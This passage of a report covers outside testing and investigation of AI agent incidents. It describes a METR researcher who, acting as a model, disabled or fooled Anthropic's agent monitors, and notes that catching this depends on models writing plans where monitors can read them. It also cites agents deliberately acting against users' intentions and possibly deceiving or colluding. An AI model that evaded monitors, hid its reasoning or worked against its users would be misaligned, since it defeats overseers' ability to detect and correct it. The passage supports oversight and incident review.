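Most of these measures leave an organisation to test its own claims, but outsiders can find weaknesses that it has missed or prefers not to see. Earlier in 2026, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors its agents for severe misbehaviour. Acting in place of a model, the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, according to METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026). But monitors that also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the researcher almost immediately, so METR thought the models of the time would find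 it very hard to do the same. That conclusion also needs re-testing, because it depends on models continuing to write their plans where a monitor can read them.

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, METR proposed that independent researchers investigate serious incidents of this kind. Under the plan, which The Decoder describes in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, companies would log incidents systematically and investigate the worst in depth, with outsiders leading or at least reviewing those investigations. METR had already documented 44 cases in which agents at major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

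The investigators would first establish which models took part, which safeguards were on, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether the agents deceived anyone or worked together. They would also ask whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. Then they would look for the cause in the model's training and judge whether the developer's planned fixes address it. They would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. Ideally they could also retrain a model without some of that data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests that narrower ones could establish the basic facts sooner.

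METR's work at OpenAI that summer fell well short of this. Its September agreement with Anthropic offered more, including transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and as much time as METR considers necessary.

Even full access may not produce an answer. Anthropic had its own training data and still found no definitive root cause for the biased reasoning behind the Mythos 5 incident. Wider access also gives more people sensitive material, and METR has disclosed two security incidents from 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive in either incident.

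Preparing for an outside review can uncover missed evidence before the reviewers have read anything. While assembling files to send to METR, Anthropic found the transcripts that its first search had missed, which revealed its fourth incident.
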